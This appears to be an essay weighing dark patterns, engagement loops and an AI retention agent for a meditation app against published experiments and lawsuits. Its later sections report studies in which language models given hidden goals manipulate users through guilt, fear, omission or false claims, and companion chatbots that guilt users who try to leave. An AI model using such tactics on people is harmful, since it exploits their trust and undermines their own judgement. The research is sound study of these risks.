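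Still, a design can look acceptable on average even when the people who can least afford it lose money. Suppose the annual plan saves most customers money, but the customers who meant to stay for only two months and lose $40 are mainly poorer. A company that has the data can check refund requests and unused subscriptions separately for different groups. An assistant that lacks the data has some reason to prefer a page that does not depend on customers noticing a preselected option.

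### How far the numbers carry over

Effects in published experiments tend to be larger than effects in everyday use. *RCTs to Scale* (Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The table shows how much the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged.

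| Trials | Average increase | Increase relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials. A small trial reaches statistical significance only if the measured effect is large, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figures from a study with 40 participants.

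The evidence from government nudges is a weaker reason to think that dark patterns do little. Those nudges are mostly things like reworded letters and emails, which people can easily ignore, and the units rarely tested defaults. Tax offices also don't usually write letters to stop people from finishing something they have already decided to do. The card data and the newspaper experiment record real payments by very large numbers of people and still show substantial effects. However, hiding the reject button had about half as much effect in ordinary browsing as on the assigned sites, which suggests some caution about results from artificial tasks.

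Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants were members of an online survey panel doing an artificial task. They had not gone looking for a data-protection plan and never paid for one. Some of those who accepted might have stopped if they had been asked for a card number. But the researchers wrote their screens once, while a shop can test hundreds of versions and keep the one that sells most. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the tactics' relative strength than of how many customers a particular page will sway.

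Cookie choices also differ from purchases because most people care less about a cookie than about a $60 charge. Farronato and colleagues recruited people willing to install a research extension, and such people may be unusually relaxed about their data. *Designing Consent* (Tesary Lin, 2026), a later version of the paper, reports that privacy attitudes were consistent across these participants, a separate American sample and a European one. None of the experiments tested a six-screen cancellation flow for a meditation app, so applying their results to request A takes some judgement.

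### An answer to request A

The company wants a preselected annual plan, a countdown that restarts, a button reading "No thanks, I don't need peace of mind" and six screens that subscribers must go through to cancel. The table shows how acceptable each feature is under each view.

| View | Preselected annual plan | Restarting timer | Shaming button | Six cancellation screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
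| Manipulation is hidden influence | Acceptable if customers can plainly see it | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Visible to people leaving, but hidden from people signing up |
| Manipulation corrupts reasoning | Acceptable if it is honest advice for most customers | Manipulative, because the deadline is false | Manipulative, because the shame is unwarranted | Manipulative only if pressure counts |
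| The test is whose interests the design serves | Acceptable if most subscribers stay longer than six months | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Build whatever the law allows | Build it, with clear prices and renewal terms | Refuse for customers in the EU | Build it, and warn about the proposed EU act | Build them where no rule requires a simpler exit |
| The assistant shares responsibility | Ask how long subscribers stay | Leave it out | Offer neutral wording | Build a single page |

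The views differ least on the annual plan, because most of them depend on how long subscribers usually stay. The experiments show that a preselected option can win many customers who would have refused it on a neutral page, which is a further reason not to guess in the company's favour. The assistant should preselect neither plan until the company supplies those figures.

There is no respectable way to build the timer the company describes. Under the deferential view, it is acceptable only where it is legal, and under the other views it is not acceptable anywhere. The assistant should leave it out and tell the company that it has.

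**The shaming button**, a decline button worded to embarrass the customer, is the hardest case to judge. It causes a moment's discomfort, and loaded language had only a moderate effect in the experiments. Insisting on it would be petty of a client, but an assistant that objected and then built it would do little harm. The assistant should still write "No thanks" first, because that wording is enough for a decline button and most clients will probably accept it.

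The six cancellation screens deserve the firmest objection after the timer, and they may well do more damage. Obstruction was among the most effective tactics in the experiments, it works even on people who notice it, and these subscribers have already decided to cancel. The screens can also be condemned as hidden influence if we consider the moment of sale. The company would hardly print "Cancelling takes six screens" beside the subscribe button, though the difficulty of cancelling matters to anyone deciding whether to join. Amazon's four-page cancellation process led to a federal lawsuit, which may also help persuade the client.

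The company's legitimate aim is to sell subscriptions and keep the customers who benefit from them. An assistant could deliver working pages with a note like this:

> I've built both pages, with some changes. Checkout shows the monthly plan at $10 and the annual plan at $60 side by side, with the renewal date under each, and customers pick one. I've left out the restarting timer because its deadline isn't real. If the introductory price ends on a fixed date, I can add that date once you send it. The decline button says "No thanks". Cancelling takes one page, which offers a pause or a cheaper plan next to a cancel button of the same size. I've also added an email reminder a week before each annual renewal. If your figures show that most people stay longer than six months, I can preselect the annual plan and say why on the page.

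The pause and the cheaper plan give the company a fair chance to keep someone who is leaving over money or a busy month. Putting them on the same page as the cancel button lets customers leave without having to decline them first. The company will lose some renewals because of the reminder, mostly from people who had forgotten they were paying.

If the company still worries about revenue, it could run a test based on the newspaper experiment. It could offer half of its new visitors a trial that renews automatically and the other half a trial that ends by itself, then compare the revenue from everyone who saw each offer, including those who declined. It would need to track revenue for more than a year, because the newspaper's automatic renewals looked better for revenue in the first months.

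## Whether engagement loops and reward schedules serve the people who use them

The newspaper subscribers who stayed by default barely read the paper, so they were probably paying for something they did not want. Engagement loops are harder to judge because people keep using the product. Someone may open an app forty times in a day and later tell a friend she wishes she used it less. Both her use of the app and her stated wish are evidence of what she wants, and an assistant that receives request B needs a way to weigh them.

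### How unpredictable rewards sustain a habit

Operant conditioning is learning from consequences, in which an animal or a person repeats an action more often if something good has followed it. The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied this with rats and pigeons that got food by pressing a lever or pecking a disc. In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Charles Ferster and Skinner described what happens when the food comes only some of the time. The animal's behavior depends on whether the reward follows a number of actions or a stretch of time, and on whether that number or time is predictable.

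| Schedule | What earns the reward | Typical behaviour | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | A set number of actions | Fast, with a pause after each reward | A café's free tenth coffee |
| Variable ratio | An unpredictable number of actions | Fast and steady | A slot machine |
| Fixed interval | The first action after a set time | Slow at first, then faster as the time approaches | Looking out for a bus that comes every half hour |
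| Variable interval | The first action after an unpredictable time | Slower but steady | Checking for a reply to a message |

Behaviour learned on an unpredictable schedule also lasts longer once the rewards stop. One explanation is that the change is harder to notice. If a lever has always produced food, one failure is a clear sign that something is different. If it has produced food on one press in five, at random, then ten failures in a row will happen by chance about one time in nine:

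chance of ten failures = (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

This explanation fits pigeons better than gamblers, who know the odds are against them and still play. Telling people that a reward is random may therefore do little to make it less compelling.

Loot boxes follow a variable ratio schedule, since any purchase might contain the item the player wants. For *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (2018), David Zendle and Paul Cairns surveyed more than 7,000 players and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on the boxes. The survey could not show whether the boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them.

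Infinite scroll works similarly, because any swipe may bring something dull or delightful. It also removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might have stopped. Aza Raskin, who developed it, told the BBC, as quoted by RLS Media, that people "just keep scrolling" when their brains get no time to catch up with their impulses. Notifications add a cue that a reward may be waiting, so people learn to check.

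A streak is different because it is predictable, and people come back to avoid losing the count. In *On or Off Track* (2023), Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch found that people were more likely to continue an activity when a log showed an unbroken streak than when it showed a broken one, even if they had done the same amount, because keeping the streak had become a goal of its own. A meditator with a long streak may therefore open the app for thirty seconds just before midnight, which keeps the streak going without making her any calmer. If she misses a day, the reset to zero may also make her less likely to return, so this part of request B could harm the company as well.

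### Paying people to scroll less and letting them set limits

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured how far people's use of social media exceeds what they would choose in advance. The study recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

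Allcott and colleagues treat addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today increases demand for it tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people consume more than they would have chosen beforehand. They designed a separate treatment to detect each.

To detect habit formation, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, this group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, about a third of the original reduction. In the three weeks after that, the difference was 12 minutes a day, about a fifth of the original reduction.

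To detect self-control problems, researchers let a randomly chosen group set a daily limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and 78% kept limits that restricted them until the final weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool, which suggests that they did not wholeheartedly want to use the apps as much as they did.

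The 22-minute figure understates the problem, because excess use one day also strengthens the habit that leads to excess use the next. Allcott and colleagues included both effects in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate depends on simplifying assumptions, such as habits fading at a constant rate, but most of the alternatives they tried produced larger effects.

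The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use during a pandemic, and they were not representative of American adults. The surveys also guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so offering the tool alone would probably have had a smaller effect. However, reweighting the sample to resemble the national population increased the estimated effect of self-control problems.

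Participants differed widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. People can also benefit from something they overuse. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, but they also cite estimates that single platforms provide Americans with benefits worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

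### Choosing in advance and choosing in the moment

The 2026 brief proposes calling a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if they enjoy it enough to want to allow themselves more of it. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so a company that counts only daily sessions cannot tell which it has built.

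This proposal needs a defence because it gives priority to the judgement people make beforehand. Someone who plans her week on Sunday evening does not feel how tired she will be on Thursday, and she may say she wants less screen time because it sounds respectable. Sugden would add that nothing in psychology shows that the self who plans is her true self. Even the "as judged by themselves" standard does not settle which of her judgements should count.

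The experiment partly addresses this. Participants who kept their limits for twelve weeks had lived through many tired evenings and could have loosened the limits on any day, with the change taking effect the next. They therefore knew what it was like to be tempted when they chose to keep the limits. Their choice was also more than a stated preference, because they gave up access to apps they enjoyed. No researcher decided how much use was good for them, and the 42% who were content could carry on as before.

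The evidence gives less guidance about people who never ask for a limit. Participants without the tool repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps, by about 6 minutes a day, even right after the researchers reminded them of their recent use. So some people who would benefit from a limit will not see the need for one. A designer cannot assume either that everyone who leaves a feature on has endorsed it or that they are all addicted.

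A sensible compromise is to enforce the limits people set for themselves but let them override a limit after a short wait. Allcott and colleagues randomly varied whether participants could override a limit immediately, after two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all. A short wait should help if temptation passes quickly, because the person is then deciding about later use rather than the next few seconds. The team is still analysing how well each version balances commitment against flexibility. Apple's and Google's built-in tools currently let people override a limit immediately.

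### People who would pay for everyone to leave

People may also keep using a product because everyone else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, 2025) asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, with real payments at stake. If other students stayed on the platform, they wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, so by the usual measure both products were valuable to their users.

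The students then considered a deactivation that would include other students at their university as well as themselves. On average, they were willing to pay $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. The researchers found that fear of missing out played an important part. Many students would have preferred that nobody use the platforms, but using them was better than being the only one absent.

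This finding weakens the common argument that people must benefit from a product because they keep choosing it. Each student was choosing sensibly, given what the others did. Screen limits would not solve the problem, because it does not come from weak self-control. The problem would have very little effect on a meditation app that people use alone, but it could have much more if the company added shared streaks, since quitting would then also mean letting down a friend.

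### Trials that change one feature

An assistant builds features, so trials that alter one feature at a time are more useful to it than estimates for whole platforms.

In the largest such trial, a team led by Andrew Guess studied more than 40,000 consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 American election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). For three months, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the personalized order chosen by the platform's algorithm, and they spent much less time on the platforms. This shows that the algorithm's ranking holds people's attention, but not whether they were glad of it, because they would also have spent less time there if they had found the chronological feed worse.

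Autoplay has a similar effect on television viewing. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues studied 76 American Netflix users and found that turning autoplay off shortened their sessions and reduced their daily viewing. Autoplay makes continuing the default, so people might watch another episode that they would not have chosen to start. Few people would say they miss an episode they didn't go on to watch, so autoplay is a better candidate than the feed for what Allcott and colleagues call an addictive feature.

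In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Nicholas Fitz and colleagues assigned 237 people in India to receive their notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all. After two weeks, those who received three batches a day reported feeling more attentive, productive and in control of their phones than those who received notifications as usual. Those who received none gained few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something. The predictable timing of the batches may have helped, because people who know when messages will arrive have less reason to keep checking.

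Even a brief interruption can change behaviour. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023), David Grüning and colleagues followed 280 people using an app that makes them wait a few seconds before opening a chosen program and then asks whether they still want to. Users changed their minds 36% of the time, and over six weeks they tried to open the program 37% less often. They had all chosen to use the app, so some of the decline may reflect their own determination.

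### A prize draw that patients agree to

One of the best-supported treatments for addiction to cocaine and methamphetamine uses random rewards and streaks, so these techniques are not wrong in themselves. The treatment, called contingency management, rewards patients for meeting a goal, usually a urine test that shows no drug use. Nancy Petry and colleagues (2005) tested a prize-based version in *Effect of prize-based incentives on outcomes in stimulant abusers in outpatient psychosocial treatment programs*.

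The trial enrolled 415 people at eight American clinics and lasted twelve weeks. All received their clinic's normal care, and half could also draw slips from a bowl whenever they tested negative. Of the 500 slips, 250 were marked only "Good job", 209 were good for a prize worth about $1, 40 for one worth about $20, and one for a prize worth up to $100. The average draw was worth a little over $2. Patients got more draws as their run of negative tests lengthened, and the number dropped back after a positive or missed test.

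Draws from the bowl follow a variable ratio schedule, and the growing number of draws is a streak that resets, so the treatment contains two of the features in request B. Patients who could win prizes stayed in treatment longer, and their odds of going all twelve weeks without a positive test were about 4.5 times those of patients who could not. The prizes cost about $200 per patient.

The benefit persists after the prizes stop, but it is much smaller. Meredith Ginley and colleagues (2021) combined 23 trials of contingency management that retested patients up to a year after treatment. Patients who had received contingency management had 22% higher odds of abstinence than those in the comparison groups.

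The prize bowl is acceptable for several reasons. Patients enter treatment to stop using drugs, and the prizes reward them for doing so. They know what is in the bowl and when the draws will end. The clinic gains nothing if patients come to enjoy drawing slips. Some patients enrol under pressure from a court or family, so their consent is imperfect, but most of them still share the goal. A meditation app that rewards people for opening it uses the same psychology for a goal that may be only the company's.

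Commitment contracts are a clearer case, because the person puts up her own money. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, describes a savings account that a bank in the Philippines offered to smokers. Customers paid in money for six months, then took a urine test and lost the money to charity if they failed. Only 11% of those offered the account opened one. Smokers offered the account, including those who declined it, were on average 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who received no offer, and the difference remained in surprise tests after a year.

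The low uptake is typical. In a trial with employees of the American pharmacy company CVS and their relatives and friends, Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015) offered some smokers a reward of about $800 for quitting and others a similar sum that included a $150 deposit of their own. About 90% accepted the pure reward, but only 14% accepted the version with a deposit. More people quit overall in the groups offered the pure reward, although the deposit seemed to work better for people willing to make one. Strong commitments can therefore suit the people who choose them but be a poor default for everyone else.

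### The Los Angeles verdict and the settlement with Meta

American courts have begun to consider engagement loops, mostly those that affect children. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because federal law protects platforms from liability for what other people post.

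The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with $2.1 million of the punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed on 7 July, and YouTube had also appealed by mid-July, according to News Radio 96.7's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

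A much larger case, brought against Meta by state attorneys general, went to trial in Oakland on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company had prioritized how often and how long people used its products over their safety. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying of the company that "they are not going to make any money" if people step away. The trial ended after eight days, before Mark Zuckerberg could testify, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. It did not admit wrongdoing.

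The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists terms for users under 18 in a settlement that was subject to court approval. The terms include a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide like counts and silence most notifications at night and during school hours. Orlando Weekly adds that young users will see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use and will be able to turn off autoplay.

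The time limits are on by default, but teenagers have to opt in to the non-personalized feed. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University called this a missed opportunity because few people change their default settings. She also told Jackson (2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*) that users dislike chronological feeds and that she would rather let them pick the topics and people they see. Her alternative fits the evidence better, since it lets users say what they want instead of only offering them a duller product.

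A second Los Angeles trial, whose plaintiffs also complained of endless scrolling, never reached a verdict. Meta settled with a plaintiff on 30 October during jury selection, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap, the last defendant, settled three days later. The settlements show that these features have become a legal risk, but they don't establish what the law requires of a company whose users are adults.

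### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Many scientists object to the word "addiction" in these cases. The main American manual of mental disorders recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not include social media addiction. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, thinks the word may suit a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious harm to their lives. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes her view that it is wrong for the vast majority of users. She argues that calling everyone addicted weakens the case against platforms, because it shifts attention from their designs to diagnosing individuals.

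In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025) found that 18% of a sample of American Instagram users agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only about 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. People felt less control over their use when the researchers led them to think of it as an addiction. An app that told its users they were addicted could have the same effect.

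Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" in the economists' sense, so their 31% is a share of minutes, not of people who are ill. Someone who spends twenty minutes a day more than she would like on Instagram has a reasonable complaint even though she has no disorder. An assistant can ask whether the people who use streaks would have chosen them, without having to decide whether streaks are clinically addictive.

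### An answer to request B

The meditation company wants a daily streak that resets to zero, a notification when the streak is about to end, and rewards at random times. Meta sells advertising, so it gains from every extra minute of use, but the meditation company charges $10 a month whether a subscriber opens the app once a day or ten times. It needs her to find the subscription worth renewing, and daily sessions are only a rough sign of that.

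| View | Streak that resets | Notification that it is about to end | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation is hidden influence | Not manipulative, because users can see how it works | Not manipulative | Manipulative if users do not know that the timing is meant to keep them checking |
| Manipulation corrupts reasoning | Manipulative if it makes one missed day feel like lost progress | Acceptable as a plain reminder, manipulative if it causes alarm | Doubtful: no false belief, but a distraction from the reasons to meditate |
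| The test is whose interests the design serves | Acceptable for users who would choose it knowing about the reset | Acceptable for users who want it | Fails if people earn rewards for opening the app |
| Build whatever the law allows | Build it for adults | Build it for adults | Build them for adults, and warn about the proposed EU rules |
| The assistant shares responsibility | Offer a gentler version | Build it switched off | Replace them with rewards for meditating |

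The random rewards come out worst, although the prize bowl shows that random rewards can serve the people who use them. Here they encourage people to check the app, which isn't why people download a meditation app. If the company also sold extra chances to win, the rewards would become loot boxes, and the assistant should refuse to build those for an app that attracts anxious people. Under every view, the assistant should ask whether children use the app, since both the law and the evidence about self-control are reasons for more caution with children.

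Three changes could improve the verdicts, but they do not help equally.

| Change | Effect on the streak and its notification | Effect on random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The user sets the goal | Large: both now support something she has chosen | Small, unless the rewards depend on reaching her goal |
| An off switch | Small if the features start on, large if they start off | The same, and it may satisfy the proposed EU rules |
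| Rewards that fade | Small, though reminders can become rarer too | Large if people earn them by meditating, harmful if they earn them by opening the app |

Letting users set their own goals changes the design most. If a subscriber says she wants to meditate four days a week, the app can count the weeks in which she does. Missing a Tuesday then doesn't count against her, and she has no reason to open the app at midnight just to keep a streak. The notification becomes a reminder she asked for, at a time she picked.

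An off switch helps users much less than it seems to. In the screen-time experiment, 89% of people set limits when the researchers guided them through it, but people rarely use the similar tools already on their phones, partly because they have to find them in a settings menu. The assistant should therefore put the choice on a sign-up screen and leave the features off until the user turns them on. The app could ask again after a month, because someone who initially wanted daily reminders may tire of them.

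Fading rewards need the most care. Trainers often make rewards gradually rarer because this makes a behaviour last. If a meditation app rewards finished sessions in the first weeks and then tapers off, a user may keep meditating without the rewards, or even without the app. The same schedule applied to opening the app may leave her checking it without benefiting from it. The code would be almost identical in both cases, so the assistant has to look at which event triggers the reward.

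The assistant could build the weekly count, the optional reminder, and a short series of rewards for finished sessions that ends after about two months. It would leave out the random timing and say so, but offer to add surprise rewards later as an option that the app explains and keeps off by default. It should also suggest measuring success by the share of users who reach their own goals instead of by daily sessions. To test whether the streak helps, the company could randomly give half of the users who ask for one a streak and the other half a plain calendar of their sessions, then compare how many in each group are still meditating a month after their first missed week.

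## Whether a persuasion system that tells only the truth can still manipulate

Unlike streaks and random rewards, the retention agent in request C would use arguments to change behaviour. It could ask a subscriber why she is leaving and tailor its reply to her answer, which seems to engage her reason in a way that a preselected box does not. The meditation company might therefore think it can avoid manipulating her by having the agent tell her only true things.

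### The case for true and relevant arguments

Someone who offers true, relevant premises and lets the listener draw the conclusion seems to treat the listener as a thinking person. The argumentation theorists Ana Nettel and Georges Roque hold a similar view. Argument and manipulation can both persuade, but Nettel and Roque see no ethical problem with argument because the listener accepts the reasons and so consents to their effect.

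Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, tests this view with an example. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her strongly pro-choice position. She leaves them out because she thinks he would be mistaken to do so. Everything she does tell him is accurate and relevant, she believes her conclusion, and he wanted the discussion, so it is unclear what, if anything, she has done wrong.

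Gorin's manipulators also gave good reasons, but they were hiding a further plan. Anna has no such plan, so her case is a harder test. She can add that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and free to read more, and that it matters whether he ends up believing the truth.

### Deliberately leaving evidence out

Breakey calls Anna's conduct rational manipulation and gives it five conditions:

1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
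2. She believes the claim is true and rationally justified.
3. She knows of true information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves that information out, because she fears it would mislead him into rejecting the claim.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob by giving him an edited case, because he never agreed to hear one and because she replaces his judgement about what is relevant with her own. Her approach also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", the publicity test applied to a conversation, since it would not work if Bob understood what she was doing. Bob's freedom to read more does not excuse her, because he has no reason to look for facts he does not know are missing. The victim of a lie could also check the facts, and that does not excuse the liar. Bob may also abandon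 his new belief, and stop trusting Anna, when he comes across the missing facts elsewhere.

Nobody can mention everything, and Breakey allows persuaders to put their strongest points first or to omit an objection for lack of time. Lack of time doesn't excuse an omission in a long conversation, and hiding a fact in the small print counts as suppressing it. A chat agent has even less excuse for leaving something out, because it can easily add a sentence and may have access to the subscriber's records.

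A company that does not believe the subscriber should stay fails the second condition, so it is not a rational manipulator by this definition. Breakey does not claim that this makes the company's argument permissible. Hiding evidence against a claim one does not believe is worse than what Anna did.

The fifth condition allows several exceptions, in which the listener knows to look elsewhere for whatever is left out. Courts tell jurors that certain evidence, such as a defendant's past misconduct, may be kept from them, so a lawyer who omits it isn't manipulating them. People expect politicians and salespeople to present only their own side, but not to lie. They don't expect an opponent in an open quarrel to help them, or a scientist to bring up pseudoscience.

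The company could claim the salesperson's exception for its agent, but this may fail because the exception requires a compelling reason to expect a sales pitch. In Breakey's example of a friend who sells cars, a buyer could reasonably expect the friend to be frank about a car's faults. A subscriber who presses "Cancel" and sees a chat window that reads "How can I help?" may likewise think she has reached customer service, and the company has given her reason to think so.

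### Political persuasion with facts

Two large projects measured how much language models can change political opinions and how accurate the models' claims were. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

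The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight prompts. The prompt to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt only to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts to appeal to participants' moral values, or to draw out their views at length before arguing, worked less well than the basic prompt.

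The most persuasive settings also produced less accurate claims. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% under the other prompts to 62% when the prompt asked for facts.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it persuaded people no better. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. But across the experiments, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A company that keeps its agent truthful may therefore lose very little persuasive power.

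*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also found that models persuaded mainly with relevant facts and evidence. In the main experiment, described in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

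The models had instructions to stick to facts but still made some false claims. In the United States, Canada and Poland, models supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims.

Neither project measured what the models left out. Fact-checkers can rate only the claims a model makes, so a completely one-sided case could score 100% for accuracy. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, says in remarks reprinted by The Good Men Project that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". No experiment described here compares a one-sided true case with a balanced one, so the size of omission's effect is unknown.

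### How often a model manipulates and how far it persuades

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (March 2026), separately measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and how far it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The study ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements.

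Two thirds of the participants discussed the issue with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In half of these conversations, the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques. In the other half, it had the goal but also had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The remaining participants read cards that favoured one side. Everyone then had a chance to act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

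A second model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the first model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal.

The version of the model explicitly told to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies, but persuasion did not increase to match. On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. The instructions to manipulate did lead more people to reverse their view of the supplements, and more to strengthen the view they already held about the funds.

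People changed their beliefs and behaviour less in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, but changed their beliefs more where it made them distrust their surroundings or maligned other groups. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers need to measure both attempts at manipulation and their effects, since neither reliably predicts the other. They count an attempt as a harm even if it fails, because it disrespects the person's ability to deliberate. This gives an assistant a reason to leave appeals to guilt out of a script, whether or not they would work.

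### Advice with a hidden motive

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) found a similar gap in ordinary advice. Its 1,035 participants, in the United States and Britain, asked GPT-4o about everyday problems, such as loneliness or whether to start investing. Some versions of the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as making participants more dependent on it or promoting spending. Others had a hidden aim meant to benefit them. Some versions also had a profile of the participant's values and personality. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation.

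The researchers then applied four existing methods for automatically detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, but the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. Models that tried to predict the movement directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which a hidden incentive alone was almost as effective as explicit psychological tactics at steering people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. A model with a hidden aim may not need recognizable tricks, because it can influence people a lot by choosing what to recommend and what to leave out.

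Personalization seems to add little to persuasion, at least in politics. In Hackenburg's experiments, information about the participant added only 0.43 points to the models' effect, and no method of using it added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues found that messages were more persuasive when they matched people's psychological profiles. A meditation app may also have a record of what has been keeping a subscriber awake, which is more intimate than anything in a political survey, so the political results are weak grounds for letting the agent use that information.

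### Guilt and curiosity when people say goodbye

The closest evidence to request C comes from AI companions, chatbots marketed as friends or partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user, chat briefly and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five apps gave emotionally manipulative replies to 37.4% of the goodbyes on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

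The researchers then tested such replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. They received one of six replies and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
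|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
| Curiosity: it wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 60 |
| Guilt: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer, but enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger helped explain the extra messages after every manipulative reply. In a sample of people who continued, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, and one reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough." A company that treated these messages as engagement would be including people who were trying to leave.

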